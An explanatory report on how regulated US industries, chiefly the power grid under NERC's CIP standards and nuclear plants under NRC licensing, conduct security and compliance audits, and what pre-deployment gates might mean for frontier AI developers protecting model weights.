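# Pre-deployment compliance audits: how regulated industries do them, and what they would mean for frontier AI developers

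## What is a compliance audit, and what can it settle before a start?

A compliance audit examines whether an organisation meets stated requirements, based on evidence and carried out by someone who isn't responsible for the work. Power companies, hospitals, payment processors and defence contractors in the United States all face security checks of this kind. In some industries the result decides whether an activity may begin. For example, nobody may run a nuclear plant without a licence. Policy researchers now ask whether something similar should apply to frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Security matters a great deal in that debate because a trained model consists of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

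ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the usual definition, which comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented way of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria, meaning the requirements. "Independent" here means only that the auditor is not responsible for what is being audited, so an employee from another department can qualify. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) therefore sort audits by who conducts them. The organisation itself conducts a first-party audit, a customer or other interested party conducts a second-party audit, and a certification body or a regulator conducts a third-party audit.

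Some regimes accept self-attestation, an organisation's own signed statement that it complies, instead of an audit. The US Department of Defense at first relied on such statements for its contractors' cybersecurity. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of US security regimes for the research organisation RAND, reports that audits of a sample of contractors in 2019 found basics such as multifactor authentication missing. The department now requires many contractors to be independently assessed as part of the contract award.

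### One requirement, from rule to repair

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the companies that run the power grid. NERC's *CIP-004-7*, in force since 1 January 2024, deals with the people who have access to the grid's computer systems, and one part of it covers leavers. When someone's employment ends, the company must remove that person's ability to enter protected areas unescorted and to log in remotely, and it must finish within 24 hours. The rule applies to systems in the high-impact category, and to medium-impact systems that have a network connection to the outside. (NERC has asked for the retirement of this version as part of a wider revision, so the details may change.)

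To meet the rule, the company needs a control, which is any measure an organisation takes to meet a requirement. Here it might be an automatic message from the personnel office to the security desk, where someone switches off the leaver's badge and remote login. To meet the 24-hour deadline, the company only has to cut off the leaver's ability to get in. For high-impact systems, it has 30 days to revoke the leaver's individual user accounts.

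The auditor then needs evidence. ISO's definition, reproduced in ERA's *Audit evidence*, covers records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the requirements and can be verified. For the leaver rule, NERC's example is a dated sign-off form together with logs showing that the person no longer has access. An auditor can pick names from a list of everyone who left during the year and compare each person's hour of departure with the hour in the log. A manager's assurance that the desk always acts the same day counts for little without evidence to support it.

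If the log shows a gap, the auditor records a finding, which is a conclusion that the company did not meet the requirement. NERC grades the severity by how many leavers the company missed. Missing one is a moderate violation, missing two is high, and missing three or more is severe. Having no removal programme is also severe. The law firm White & Case summarises a case in which a power company in the western United States twice failed to cut off a contractor's former staff in time. The company reported itself and received a grade of high. Self-reported breaches go into the same record as an auditor's findings. In a settlement that carried a $500,000 penalty, for example, NERC listed each violation's requirement, severity and risk, and how it came to light.

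The last step is repair, often under a corrective action plan, a dated list of the fixes the organisation must make. Cancelling one forgotten badge fixes that instance but may leave the cause in place. Hattery's *Enforcement Explained* describes a pattern that ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that enforces the grid standards, has seen many times. A contractor's employee leaves, the contractor does not tell the power company, and the access stays open, in some cases for months. This has happened even where the contract required prompt notice. Hattery's remedies address the cause: a daily staff list from the contractor that the power company's security office checks, a weekly check for unused access, and a closer look at whether the contractor's people need unescorted access at all.

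### Audits, model evaluations and safety cases

Discussion of AI releases often runs together three activities that answer different questions.

| | Question | Typical evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Does the organisation meet the stated requirements? | Logs, dated records, interviews, inspection of systems | Findings, requirement by requirement |
| Model evaluation | What can this system do? | Test tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software | A measure of capability or behaviour |
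| Safety case | Is the risk of this particular use acceptable? | A structured argument that draws on tests, audits and engineering analysis | A claim that a reviewer accepts or rejects |

How well a developer controls access doesn't show how dangerous its model is. A developer might revoke every departing employee's access within an hour and still have a model that gives expert help with cyberattacks. Another developer's model might show no dangerous capabilities in any test, even though half the staff can copy its weights to a laptop.

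A safety case has to combine the two kinds of fact. For example, a developer might argue that (1) evaluations show a thief could do serious damage with this model, (2) the weights therefore need protection against well-funded criminal groups, (3) these controls provide that protection, (4) an audit has confirmed that the controls are in place, and (5) the remaining risk is therefore acceptable. The audit supports only the fourth statement. A reviewer could accept the audit in full and still reject the case, because the third statement, that these controls would stop such a group, needs to be supported by argument and testing.

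The vocabulary is not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing a training run used, and "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of models, systems or the organisations that operate them. The audits it proposes combine both and are much broader than compliance audits, because they check developers against their own claims as well as outside standards. A reader told that a developer has undergone "third-party evaluation" still has to find out whether anyone examined the company or only the model.

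### Gates and recurring audits

A pre-deployment gate is a rule that an activity may not start until a named body has found the requirements met. A recurring audit takes place at intervals while the organisation operates, and a company that fails one usually carries on while it repairs the fault.

Several industries require approval before a start. Besides the nuclear licence, examples include FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, and the clearances that contractors need before handling classified work. But much of what regulated industries call auditing is recurring. Under NERC's standard, companies keep their evidence for three years, and if the last audit was longer ago than that, the enforcement body may ask for other proof covering the whole time since. In health care, as Mitch and colleagues describe, more than a million providers, insurers and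 related businesses fall under the federal privacy law HIPAA, far too many for routine visits. The regulator relies on random audits, complaints and breach reports, and clinics open without waiting for a HIPAA audit. The grid and health care are therefore weaker precedents than they sound for holding back an AI model until its developer passes an audit. They show that outsiders can examine security practice repeatedly, but they offer little evidence about making a start conditional on the result.

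The two also differ in what the auditor can see. An auditor checking the leaver rule at a plant that has not opened can read the procedure, watch the security desk disable a test badge, and ask who covers the weekend. She cannot check whether the procedure worked when people left, because nobody has left yet. An audit before a new operation starts can therefore test only design and readiness, and performance has to be tested in later audits. An AI developer about to release its next model already has staff, leavers and valuable weights on its systems, so an audit before that release could draw on months of logs.

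Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessment made at one moment, such as just before deployment, can quickly go out of date. For AI, they say, an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Older approval systems handle the same problem by making permission revocable. A cloud provider that falls out of compliance can lose its FedRAMP authorisation, and a nuclear operator can lose its licence.

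### Fixed rules and flexible ones

How much an auditor has to judge depends on the wording of the requirement. The 24-hour rule is prescriptive, meaning it fixes what the company must do and by when. Two auditors with the same logs should reach the same answer. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that prescriptive rules for classified information were easier to understand and follow for this reason. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and one expert described organisations that complete the listed steps and assume they are secure.

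An outcome-based requirement states the required result and leaves the method open. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal programme whose legal authority expired in 2023, required high-risk sites to meet 18 such standards, including deterring theft. Mitch and colleagues at RAND give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals for research. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would make little sense on an open campus, and controlled doors on that one building could work better. But the auditor then has to decide whether the doors are good enough, and Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

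Under risk-informed requirements, the safeguards an organisation needs depend on the risks it faces. HIPAA, for instance, requires health care providers to assess the risks to their patients' records and choose protections to match. The auditor must judge whether the assessment is credible and whether the protections fit it. The organisation also has to do more of the work, and smaller providers have reported trouble completing the assessments.

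Most real standards mix these types. NERC sets the deadline for removing a leaver's access in hours, but lets each company decide who needs access. An auditor can check that the company has a process for making that decision, but has much less basis for disputing the decision itself. The corresponding FedRAMP text requires a cloud provider to disable a leaver's access within an "organization-defined time period". Someone has to set that period before an auditor can test the control, and a long period makes the control easy to pass.

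### The regime around the audit

An audit does little without the rest of a compliance regime. Mitch and colleagues identify four elements that a regime needs. The first is leadership and institutional capacity, meaning a body with the authority, money and expertise to run it. The second is a set of security requirements. The third is verification, which includes audits, incident reports, spot checks and automated scans. The fourth is enforcement, which can mean fines, publication of violations, or the loss of a licence or contract. In practice, most regimes punish only serious, repeated or wilful violations and give everyone else a chance to fix the problem.

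Their cases show what happens when one element of a regime is weak. NERC's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them until Congress made enforcement possible in 2005. The office that enforces HIPAA lost 30 per cent of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023, and was down to 60 investigators at one point, while complaints and incidents rose. FedRAMP could not keep up with the cloud providers seeking authorisation, and some federal agencies used services that had none. This case matters to anyone designing an approval process, because a slow one gives people a reason to bypass it. Mitch and colleagues conclude from such cases that regimes with an underdeveloped element achieve less compliance and leave more gaps in security. They could not say which kind of regime produces the best security, because too little of the relevant data is public.

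They also find three reasons why these regimes come into being:

- **Weak links.** Where companies depend on one another, as on the power grid or in card payments, one that neglects security can endanger all of them.
- **Catastrophic harm to outsiders.** More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility. They would bear much of the cost of a disaster there, so the owner has too little reason to spend what prevention requires.
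- **Sensitive data.** Governments impose conditions on those who hold health records or defence secrets.

Mitch and colleagues see a counterpart to each in AI: rival laboratories that skimp on security because they expect the others to, a stolen model that harms the public, and models that inform high-stakes government decisions. The reason for auditing affects the choice between a gate and a recurring audit. An audit that finds last year's failures is tolerable where failures are frequent and small, but a poor fit where the first failure could be catastrophic.

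### Whether the rules are good enough

An auditor takes the requirements as given. If a standard requires a company to cut off a dismissed engineer's access within 24 hours, a company that does so in 23 has complied, even though she could have done damage in that time. The people who write the standard decide whether 24 hours is the right limit. A penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, can show that an organisation with every required control is still easy to enter, but a compliance audit includes one only if the rules require it.

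This problem has arisen in established regimes. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. A power company could have passed every audit against those standards and still lacked some of the recommended protections. In 2020 the same office reported that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants no longer found it relevant. Brundage and colleagues therefore hold that auditing AI developers requires a meaningful set of safety and security standards, with strong incentives to comply, and that auditing cannot itself supply these.

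## How is a power company's security audited?

The 24-hour rule for leavers is one of the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, the security rules for the North American power grid. These standards are now legally binding, but for almost forty years nobody could enforce the industry's reliability rules. In November 1965, a fault near Niagara Falls blacked out about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Utilities responded by founding NERC in 1968, a council that wrote operating rules and relied on its members to follow them voluntarily. In August 2003, a larger blackout cut power to about 50 million people. The US-Canadian task force that investigated it found several breaches of NERC's voluntary rules, and its first recommendation was to make such rules mandatory, with penalties.

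In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, the power to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC's *18 CFR Part 39* (2006) contains the rules for choosing that organisation and approving its standards. FERC gave the role to NERC in July 2006. The first binding standards took effect in June 2007, and FERC approved the first CIP standards in January 2008.

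NERC drafts the standards, and the industry votes on them before they go to FERC. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a subject, but it cannot write the text. The regulated companies therefore have a strong say in their own rules. In its *Order on Governance Issues* (2006), FERC had to settle disputes that included how to divide the votes among them. Six regional bodies, including ReliabilityFirst, carry out most of the audits and propose penalties, which FERC may review.

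NERC in turn audits the six regional bodies. It once proposed replacing those audits with a different programme, but FERC's *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021) rejected the proposal and gave NERC until 30 June 2023 to submit completed audit reports on all six.

### Certification before the start

Most power companies do not have to pass a pre-deployment check. A company that owns power stations or lines registers with NERC and must then meet the standards for its type. Three kinds of grid operator must also be certified before they start operating. Balancing authorities match generation to demand within an area from moment to moment. Transmission operators run the high-voltage network. Reliability coordinators oversee a wider region and can order the other two to act.

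NERC calls this test organization certification. The applicant must show that it has the tools, processes, training and procedures to meet every reliability standard that applies to its function, including the CIP standards. The regional body assembles a team, which can include NERC staff and people from other grid operators. The team sends a questionnaire, reads the applicant's procedures and visits the control centre. During the visit, it interviews the operators, watches them use the software that displays and controls the grid, and looks at the backup site, the communication lines and the emergency plans.

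If the team finds a gap that would keep the applicant from meeting a standard, the applicant has to close it and supply evidence that it has done so before it can start. NERC makes the final decision, and the applicant can appeal a refusal.

A certified operator can face a new review after a material change that may affect real-time operations, according to *Organization Certification*, a page from MRO, the regional body for the Midwest. It gives the most common triggers as a new control system, a relocated control centre, and a change in the area the operator covers. Routine software updates are not on that list. Whoever designs such a requirement has to decide which changes are large enough to need a new review, because reviewing every change would leave the operator little time to run the grid.

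NERC now wants to oversee large computing sites. *Compliance Update* (2026), from PJM, the company that runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, describes a proposal to create two new types of registered company, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. Data centres that train AI models could fall into these groups. Registration would bring their owners under reliability standards, but it would not require them to pass a test before they start operating. The proposal covers the sites' effects on the grid, not how well they protect the models on their computers.

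### How often, and how deep

NERC's rules require an audit of the three certified types of operator at least once every three years. Other companies have no single fixed audit interval. NERC's *Risk-Based Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP)* explains that the regional bodies decide which monitoring tools to use on each company, how often and in how much depth. They can therefore monitor a small wind farm very differently from the control centre for a large city.

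The region draws up a compliance oversight plan for each company. According to MRO's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement*, this plan has to change when the company's risk does. NERC and the regions also set priorities for the whole continent in a yearly plan. For 2026 these include supply chain security, as noted in *Security Patch Management* by Texas RE, the regional body for Texas.

A region may ask for a self-certification instead of an audit. The company assesses itself against chosen requirements, and the region reviews the result. This provides more assurance than self-attestation, because someone outside the company reads the assessment, but much less than an audit.

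Auditors also look at a company's internal controls, the checks it runs on itself, such as an alarm that goes off when a security review is five days from its deadline. NERC published a guide to assessing these controls at the start of 2026, along with version 8 of its manual for monitoring and enforcement, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP February 2026 Update Letter* (2026). These controls matter because auditors examine a company for only a few weeks every few years, and the company has to notice its own mistakes in between.

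### From notice to final report

Companies have plenty of warning. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Engagement Timelines* (2025) sets out the schedule for one region:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 270 days before the evidence is due | The region tells the company that it has selected it |
| 255 days before | The region begins work on the oversight plan |
| Day zero | The company hands in all its evidence |
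| About 30 days later | The team completes its review of the evidence, then holds a final session with the company |
| 30 days after the review | The company receives a draft report |
| 50 days after the review | The company's comments are due |
| 60 days after the review | The company and NERC receive the final report |

The audit takes about a year from first notice to final report. The long notice gives the company time to collect records from many departments, but also to improve its written procedures just before the auditors arrive. These late changes are a tolerable problem because much of the evidence consists of dated records from earlier years, such as review logs, which the company can't honestly produce if nobody did the reviews.

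The formal notice gives the audit's dates and scope. In a template that MRO uses for audits across several regions, the scope covers operations and planning as well as the CIP standards. The template describes the aim as reasonable assurance, meaning the auditors look for enough evidence to support a conclusion but do not promise to find every fault.

The company also knows in advance what auditors will ask. NERC publishes an audit worksheet for each standard, with the text of the requirement, the evidence auditors expect and the steps they will take to assess it. A companion spreadsheet collects the evidence for the CIP standards. Each region used to send its own list of requests, which was a nuisance for companies that worked in several regions. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes the common version that all regions can now use.

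The requests come in two rounds. In the first, the company sends its written programmes and procedures and fills in lists covering its sites, people, portable storage, security incidents, purchases, and equipment it has reused or thrown away. Another list gives the identifier, type, impact rating and network address of each computer and related device.

The auditors then draw samples from the lists, and in the second round they ask for evidence about the computers, people or dates in the sample. If they don't specify dates, the evidence must cover the whole monitoring period. Every request has its own code, so the company and the auditors can match each file to the requirement it supports.

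A weakness of this method is that the company itself fills in the lists, so a computer missing from them cannot turn up in the sample. Site visits help, because an auditor in a control room can point to a machine in the rack and ask where it appears in the spreadsheet. Interviews can also reveal where practice differs from the written procedure. For example, the procedure may say that a supervisor approves every new account, while the person who creates the accounts may explain that the supervisor signs a batch of forms on Fridays.

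### From finding to penalty

The auditors record each finding as a "potential" noncompliance, because the company can still contest it. The region's enforcement staff then judge how much risk the lapse posed to the grid. Many minimal-risk cases end without a fine once the company has fixed the problem. More serious cases go to FERC as a notice of penalty.

Meanwhile the company submits a corrective action plan, which NERC calls a mitigation plan. The region must accept the plan and can later check that the company did the work. Nobody wants to switch off a city's control centre over a late security update, so the pressure to comply has to come from financial penalties, extra scrutiny and embarrassment.

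FERC adjusts the legal maximum penalty for inflation, and in January 2025 set it at $1,584,648 per violation per day. A violation that lasted 20 days could in theory cost a company nearly $32 million. Actual penalties are far lower, because the law ties them to the seriousness of the violation and the company's efforts to fix it. Regions also give credit for reporting a problem promptly and for cooperating.

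### One patch, with dates

A patch is software that a supplier issues to fix a flaw in its product. Once it is released, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was, so any computer without the patch becomes easier to attack. Installing a patch may take ten minutes on an office laptop, but it may require weeks of testing and a planned shutdown on a computer that controls a power station.

The second requirement of CIP-007-6 covers security patches for high- and medium-impact systems. A company must keep a list of the sources it watches for patches, usually its software suppliers. At least once every 35 calendar days, it must check those sources and decide which new security patches apply to its systems. Within 35 days of that evaluation, it must install the patch, write a dated plan for dealing with the flaw in some other way, or revise an existing plan. (NERC calls this a mitigation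 plan too, although no violation has occurred.) The company must carry out the plan by the date set in it, unless a designated senior manager or a delegate approves a change.

Suppose that a utility completed an evaluation on 2 March 2026. The next months might look like this:

| Date | What the utility does | Latest date allowed | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Evaluates new patches and finds one that applies to 12 control computers | 6 April | Sources checked, patches found, decision on each |
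| 4 May | Writes a plan, because it can't restart the computers before autumn | 6 May | The plan, with its date, protective steps and deadline |
| 5 May | Completes the next evaluation | 6 May | A new dated evaluation |
| 18 September | Installs the patch during a shutdown | 30 September, the date in the plan | Installation log and software version for each computer |

In its plan of 4 May, the utility might commit to blocking the network connection an attacker would need, watching the logs for attempts to use it, and installing the patch by the end of September. An auditor the following year could pick four of the 12 computers and a few dates from the spring, then ask for the evaluations on either side of those dates, the plan, proof that the utility blocked the connection, and the installation logs. She could also compare the software on the four machines with the list of sources. If one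 of them runs a program whose supplier isn't on the list, the utility hasn't been checking for that program's patches.

Missing a deadline is a violation even if no attacker notices. If the utility had completed its May evaluation on the 20th, 49 days after the last one, the lapse would have fallen in the lowest grade on NERC's scale. The second grade starts at 50 days and the third at 65, so an evaluation on 8 June, after 68 days, would count as high. A utility that let September pass without installing the patch or getting approval for a new date would also be in breach.

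The rule is easy to audit, but a company can comply with it and still leave flaws unfixed for a long time. A patch that a supplier released on 3 March could wait until 6 April for evaluation and until 11 May for installation, which is 69 days, and the company would have met every deadline. A plan can extend this much further, because the rule sets no maximum length for one. The rule also covers only flaws that a company learns of through a released patch. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) advises companies to look for all the vulnerabilities that may affect their systems, but presents this as good practice that goes beyond the requirement. An auditor who applies the standard as written can't record a finding against a company that ignores the advice.

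### The $10 million settlement

In January 2019 NERC sent FERC a settlement with a $10 million penalty, then the largest for breaches of the CIP standards. The settlement covered 127 violations. The regional bodies rated 13 of them as a serious risk to the grid, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal, and judged that together they posed a serious risk. NERC withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest utilities in the United States.

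The company reported some of the violations itself, and audits found others. The regional bodies traced them to common causes, including weak management involvement and business units that did not work together on security. The settlement therefore went beyond 127 separate repairs and required the company to involve its senior leaders more closely and centralize oversight of CIP compliance. Such causes rarely show in a single audit finding and become visible when someone compares many findings from the same company and asks why they recur.

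The penalty averaged about $79,000 per violation, when the legal maximum was over $1.2 million per violation per day. The total was modest for a utility with billions of dollars in annual revenue. The public notice and the years of extra oversight may have hurt the company more.

Companies report most violations themselves. NERC's yearly enforcement reports have generally put the share that companies identify at well over half. The threat of an audit may make companies look for their own faults, but the share also depends partly on incentives and on how the regions count. ReliabilityFirst's *Entity Self Reporting Upcoming Compliance Audits* (2018) explained that if auditors found a problem after the region had sent its 90-day notice, they would record it as an audit finding even if the company had already reported it. Without such a rule, a company could wait for the notice, then report everything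 it knew about and get credit for self-reporting. The share also leaves out violations that neither the company nor the auditors found.

In 2020 FERC and NERC decided to stop publishing notices of CIP violations because the details might help an attacker. The 2019 settlement is therefore one of the last large cases that outsiders can study in any depth.

### What the standards left out, and what has changed

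A 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, found gaps in the grid's standards (GAO-19-332). The GAO compared the standards with the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the main federal guide for protecting critical infrastructure.

GAO also questioned which systems had to meet the full set of rules. Under the CIP standards, a power station generally reached the medium-impact category if it controlled at least 1,500 megawatts, and far fewer requirements applied below that threshold. The analysis used to set the threshold did not cover a coordinated attack on several places at once. For example, three 1,400-megawatt stations would each fall below the threshold, but an attacker who shut them all down together would remove 4,200 megawatts from the grid. GAO recommended that FERC consider bringing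 the standards closer to the federal guide and study the risk of a coordinated attack. FERC agreed to do both.

Some of the changes since then directly concern these gaps. CIP-003-9, which took effect on 1 April 2026 according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP April 2026 Update Letter* (2026), requires companies to control suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems. NERC wrote a later version, CIP-003-11, to address coordinated attacks on such systems, and FERC proposed in September 2025 to approve it. CIP-012-2, which covers communications between control centres, has applied since 1 July 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP July 2026 Update Letter* (2026). It now also requires companies to plan for the loss of those links. In 2025 FERC also approved CIP-015-1, which requires companies to watch for intruders inside their protected networks and not only at the boundary. Its first deadlines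 are in 2028.

The largest revision has taken much longer. The older CIP standards assume that each computer is a separate box, but many companies now run several virtual machines, computers that exist only as software, on one physical computer. NERC took up the problem in 2016 as Project 2016-02. The 11 resulting standards take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). Companies may adopt them earlier, but auditors cannot hold those that wait to the new rules until that date, twelve years after the project began.

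## How does a nuclear plant earn permission to load fuel?

A company that builds a nuclear reactor in the United States faces a much harder test than a wind farm owner, who can register with NERC and start generating. It may not load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, allows it to. Fuel loading is a sensible point to require approval because, until then, bad construction mainly costs the owner money. Once the reactor has run, the fuel is highly radioactive, and faults become more dangerous and harder to repair.

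Under the older licensing process, a company needed one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to operate it. A dispute over the second could leave a finished plant idle. The builders of Seabrook in New Hampshire finished their reactor in 1986 but did not get a full-power licence until 1990, largely because of a dispute over evacuation plans. Part 52 of the NRC's regulations instead offers a combined licence to build a plant and then operate it if it passes tests set out in the licence. Congress made checking those tests a legal duty in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, according to the NRC staff instruction *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria Closure Verification Process*.

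### What the licence fixes in advance

The tests are called ITAAC, short for inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria. Each entry lists a commitment about the design, the work the company must do to check it, and the result required to pass. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, one entry required the coatings on the containment (the structure that encloses the reactor) to have a dry density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot.

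By law, the criteria must be necessary and sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, as the licence requires. Most come from the reactor design, which the NRC certifies separately, and the rest are specific to the site. The two new reactors at Vogtle, Units 3 and 4, use the AP1000 design. The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* counts 819 entries from the design and 56 specific to the site, 875 in all.

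The exact wording has legal force, so a careless phrase can create a lot of extra work. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), the NRC's review of the project, describes a flow test that specified nitrogen. The plant's nitrogen system wasn't ready and compressed air would have worked just as well, but the company needed a licence amendment and an exemption to use it. One batch of coating came out at 99.88 pounds per cubic foot, and someone had to write an analysis to show that it was acceptable. Another entry required certain sensor cables to be inspected in their final position. Workers can install those sensors only after the fuel is in, so the company could not have met the criterion in time, and the NRC had to change the licence.

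### From test to finding

The company does the tests itself. Federal regulations (eCFR) allow it to build "at its own risk" before the NRC has accepted any result, so a failed test may mean tearing out finished work at the company's expense.

After completing an entry, the company sends the NRC a closure notice that explains how it did the work and why the result meets the criterion. NRC staff read every notice and reject any that lack this explanation. Inspectors on site check whether the company did the test properly, since reviewing the notice does not establish this.

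Inspectors check a sample of the entries listed in the plant's licence. At Unit 3, the NRC targeted about 37 per cent of them, chosen by how much assurance each inspection would provide. Inspectors also compared some closure notices with the records behind them. Grid auditors use samples too, but they draw them from lists that the power company fills in. A nuclear company can't leave an entry out, because the list is part of the licence.

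Work done after a test can invalidate its result. If new information undermines an earlier result, the company must report it and show that the plant still meets the criterion. The company had to do this for three entries at Unit 3.

The public has a limited chance to object, on a timetable set out in the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*. The company announces its fuel-loading date at least 270 days ahead, and 225 days ahead it must explain how it will complete any unfinished tests. The NRC normally publishes a notice 210 days ahead, and people whose interests the plant may affect then have 60 days to request a hearing. Their request must show that the plant fails or will fail a criterion, and that the failure would have specific consequences for safety. The NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors* calls this opportunity "very narrow".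 The narrow test makes another Seabrook less likely, but outsiders need evidence that is mostly in the company's files.

Once every entry is complete, the company tells the NRC in a final notice. The NRC can then find that the plant meets all the criteria. This is called the 52.103(g) finding, after the paragraph that requires it, and in 2013 the commissioners delegated it to their staff. To load fuel, the company must also comply with the plant's technical specifications, which set its operating limits, and with other licence conditions, as Veil (2022) told the commissioners in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)*. The NRC does not verify this compliance as part of the finding.

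### Vogtle Units 3 and 4

The NRC has made this finding only twice, for the two new reactors at Vogtle. Two similar reactors in South Carolina, V.C. Summer Units 2 and 3, received their licences in the same year as Vogtle's, but the owner stopped building them in 2017.

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined licence | 10 February 2012 | 10 February 2012 |
| Company reports all criteria met | 29 July 2022 | 20 July 2023 |
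| 52.103(g) finding | 3 August 2022 | 28 July 2023 |
| Fuel loading begins | October 2022 | August 2023 |
| Commercial operation | 31 July 2023 | 29 April 2024 |

The company, Southern Nuclear, took more than ten years to meet the criteria for Unit 3, and the NRC then made the finding in five days. The NRC was quick because it had reviewed notices and inspected work throughout construction.

Unit 3 finished with 398 entries instead of 875 because the company had found the notices burdensome and the NRC agreed to merge entries and delete duplicates. This reduced the number of notices, but some merged entries became so large that the company could not close them until construction was nearly over. Unit 4 finished with 364 entries, according to NS Energy, a trade publication.

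### The cables at Unit 3

A reactor has duplicate safety systems, so that if one fails another can still shut the reactor down and cool it. A single electrical fault could damage both, so the design requires gaps or barriers between the cables of different safety systems, and between safety cables and ordinary ones.

In November and December 2020, Southern Nuclear's staff filed 57 reports of cables that were too close together, and in March 2021 the company issued a stop-work order. After investigating, the company blamed a culture in which people neither followed nor enforced the standards for electrical work. The NRC sent a special team that summer. Its *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021) describes how quality inspectors on the project had passed finished work that had faults. The inspectors noticed some faults but had workers fix them on the spot without recording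 them, so nobody saw the pattern.

The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021) reports about 600 separation faults in 22 systems. The company had found this problem itself, but in April 2021 NRC inspectors found another that it had missed. In 16 cabinets of switchgear for shutting down the reactor and its coolant pumps, safety cables ran less than an inch from ordinary ones.

The NRC grades construction findings green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of significance. Southern Nuclear argued that the two findings were really one, that the faults affected only 7 per cent of the installed cables, and that the faults in the cabinets posed very little risk. The NRC replied that the two findings concerned different requirements and were discovered separately, and that the 7 per cent figure left out faults found later. But it accepted that its first assessment, which rated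 the cabinet finding as potentially yellow, might overstate the risk, and in November 2021 it rated both findings white. Inspectors closed them in March 2022, after examining the company's repairs and its plans to prevent a repeat.

The NRC had warned the company that, before the 52.103(g) finding, it would have to resolve any cable fault that affected the ITAAC. This gave the inspectors leverage long before anyone had to decide whether to make the finding. The episode also shows why someone needs to look at the cables themselves, since at least 26 completed work packages had passed a quality inspection with faults still in place, and a reviewer who read only those records would have seen nothing wrong. The NRC recorded 121 findings at Unit 3 during construction, all green except these two, but nobody knows how many faults both the company and the NRC missed.

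### Barriers, computers and mock attacks

One of the security criteria covered the barriers that control people and vehicles entering the site. According to Nist and Lopez-Santiago, the company thought it only had to show that the barriers were in the right places, while the NRC wanted proof that they worked. The company eventually tested them.

The main rule for computers is section 73.54 of the NRC's regulations, adopted in 2009. An operator must protect the systems that serve safety, security and emergency response, along with supporting equipment whose failure would affect them. It submits a cyber security plan with its licence application, and the NRC must approve the plan. The operator identifies the devices that an attacker could use to cause harm, then protects each one. Many plants use one-way links that let data out of the control systems but not in. Inspectors pick some of these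 devices and check whether they are protected as the plan describes. They may find, for example, that a cabinet described as locked is open, or that a technician has been plugging in an unchecked laptop. NERC's grid standards exempt equipment covered by such a plan, so a nuclear plant doesn't have two regulators for the same computer.

The NRC also tests the guards. A plant must be able to withstand the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers the plant should expect. The public version includes a well-trained armed group, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but details such as the number of attackers are secret. NRC rules do not require a plant to defend itself against an enemy state.

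Since 2005, the law has required the NRC to hold a force-on-force exercise at each operating plant at least once every three years. A mock attack team with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, and the plant's guards try to stop it. A separate shift of guards provides the plant's actual security during the exercise. If the exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant must put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave.

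Under a written plan, guards may have 60 seconds to reach a certain position. In a mock attack, they may find that their radios don't work in the stairwell, or that the attackers have already passed the position. The results depend on how realistic the exercise is. In 2003 the GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, found that plants had prepared for earlier exercises by adding guards, and that some mock attackers had carried rubber guns. The NRC then redesigned the programme, but plants still know roughly when an exercise is coming.

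These exercises are recurring tests of operating plants, and the 52.103(g) finding does not depend on one. The law also does not require a comparable live attack on a plant's computers, in which a mistake could disturb a running reactor.

### Why the gate can work, and what it costs

This gate is workable partly because the plant stays in one place, its design is largely settled before construction starts, and the company and the NRC agree on the criteria years before the NRC must decide whether the plant meets them. Resident inspectors also work at the site and, at Unit 3, read the company's internal problem reports every day. The NRC can also refuse permission, which leaves the owner with a plant that earns nothing. Few products are this stable, and a frontier AI model is far less so when its developer may still be changing it days before release.

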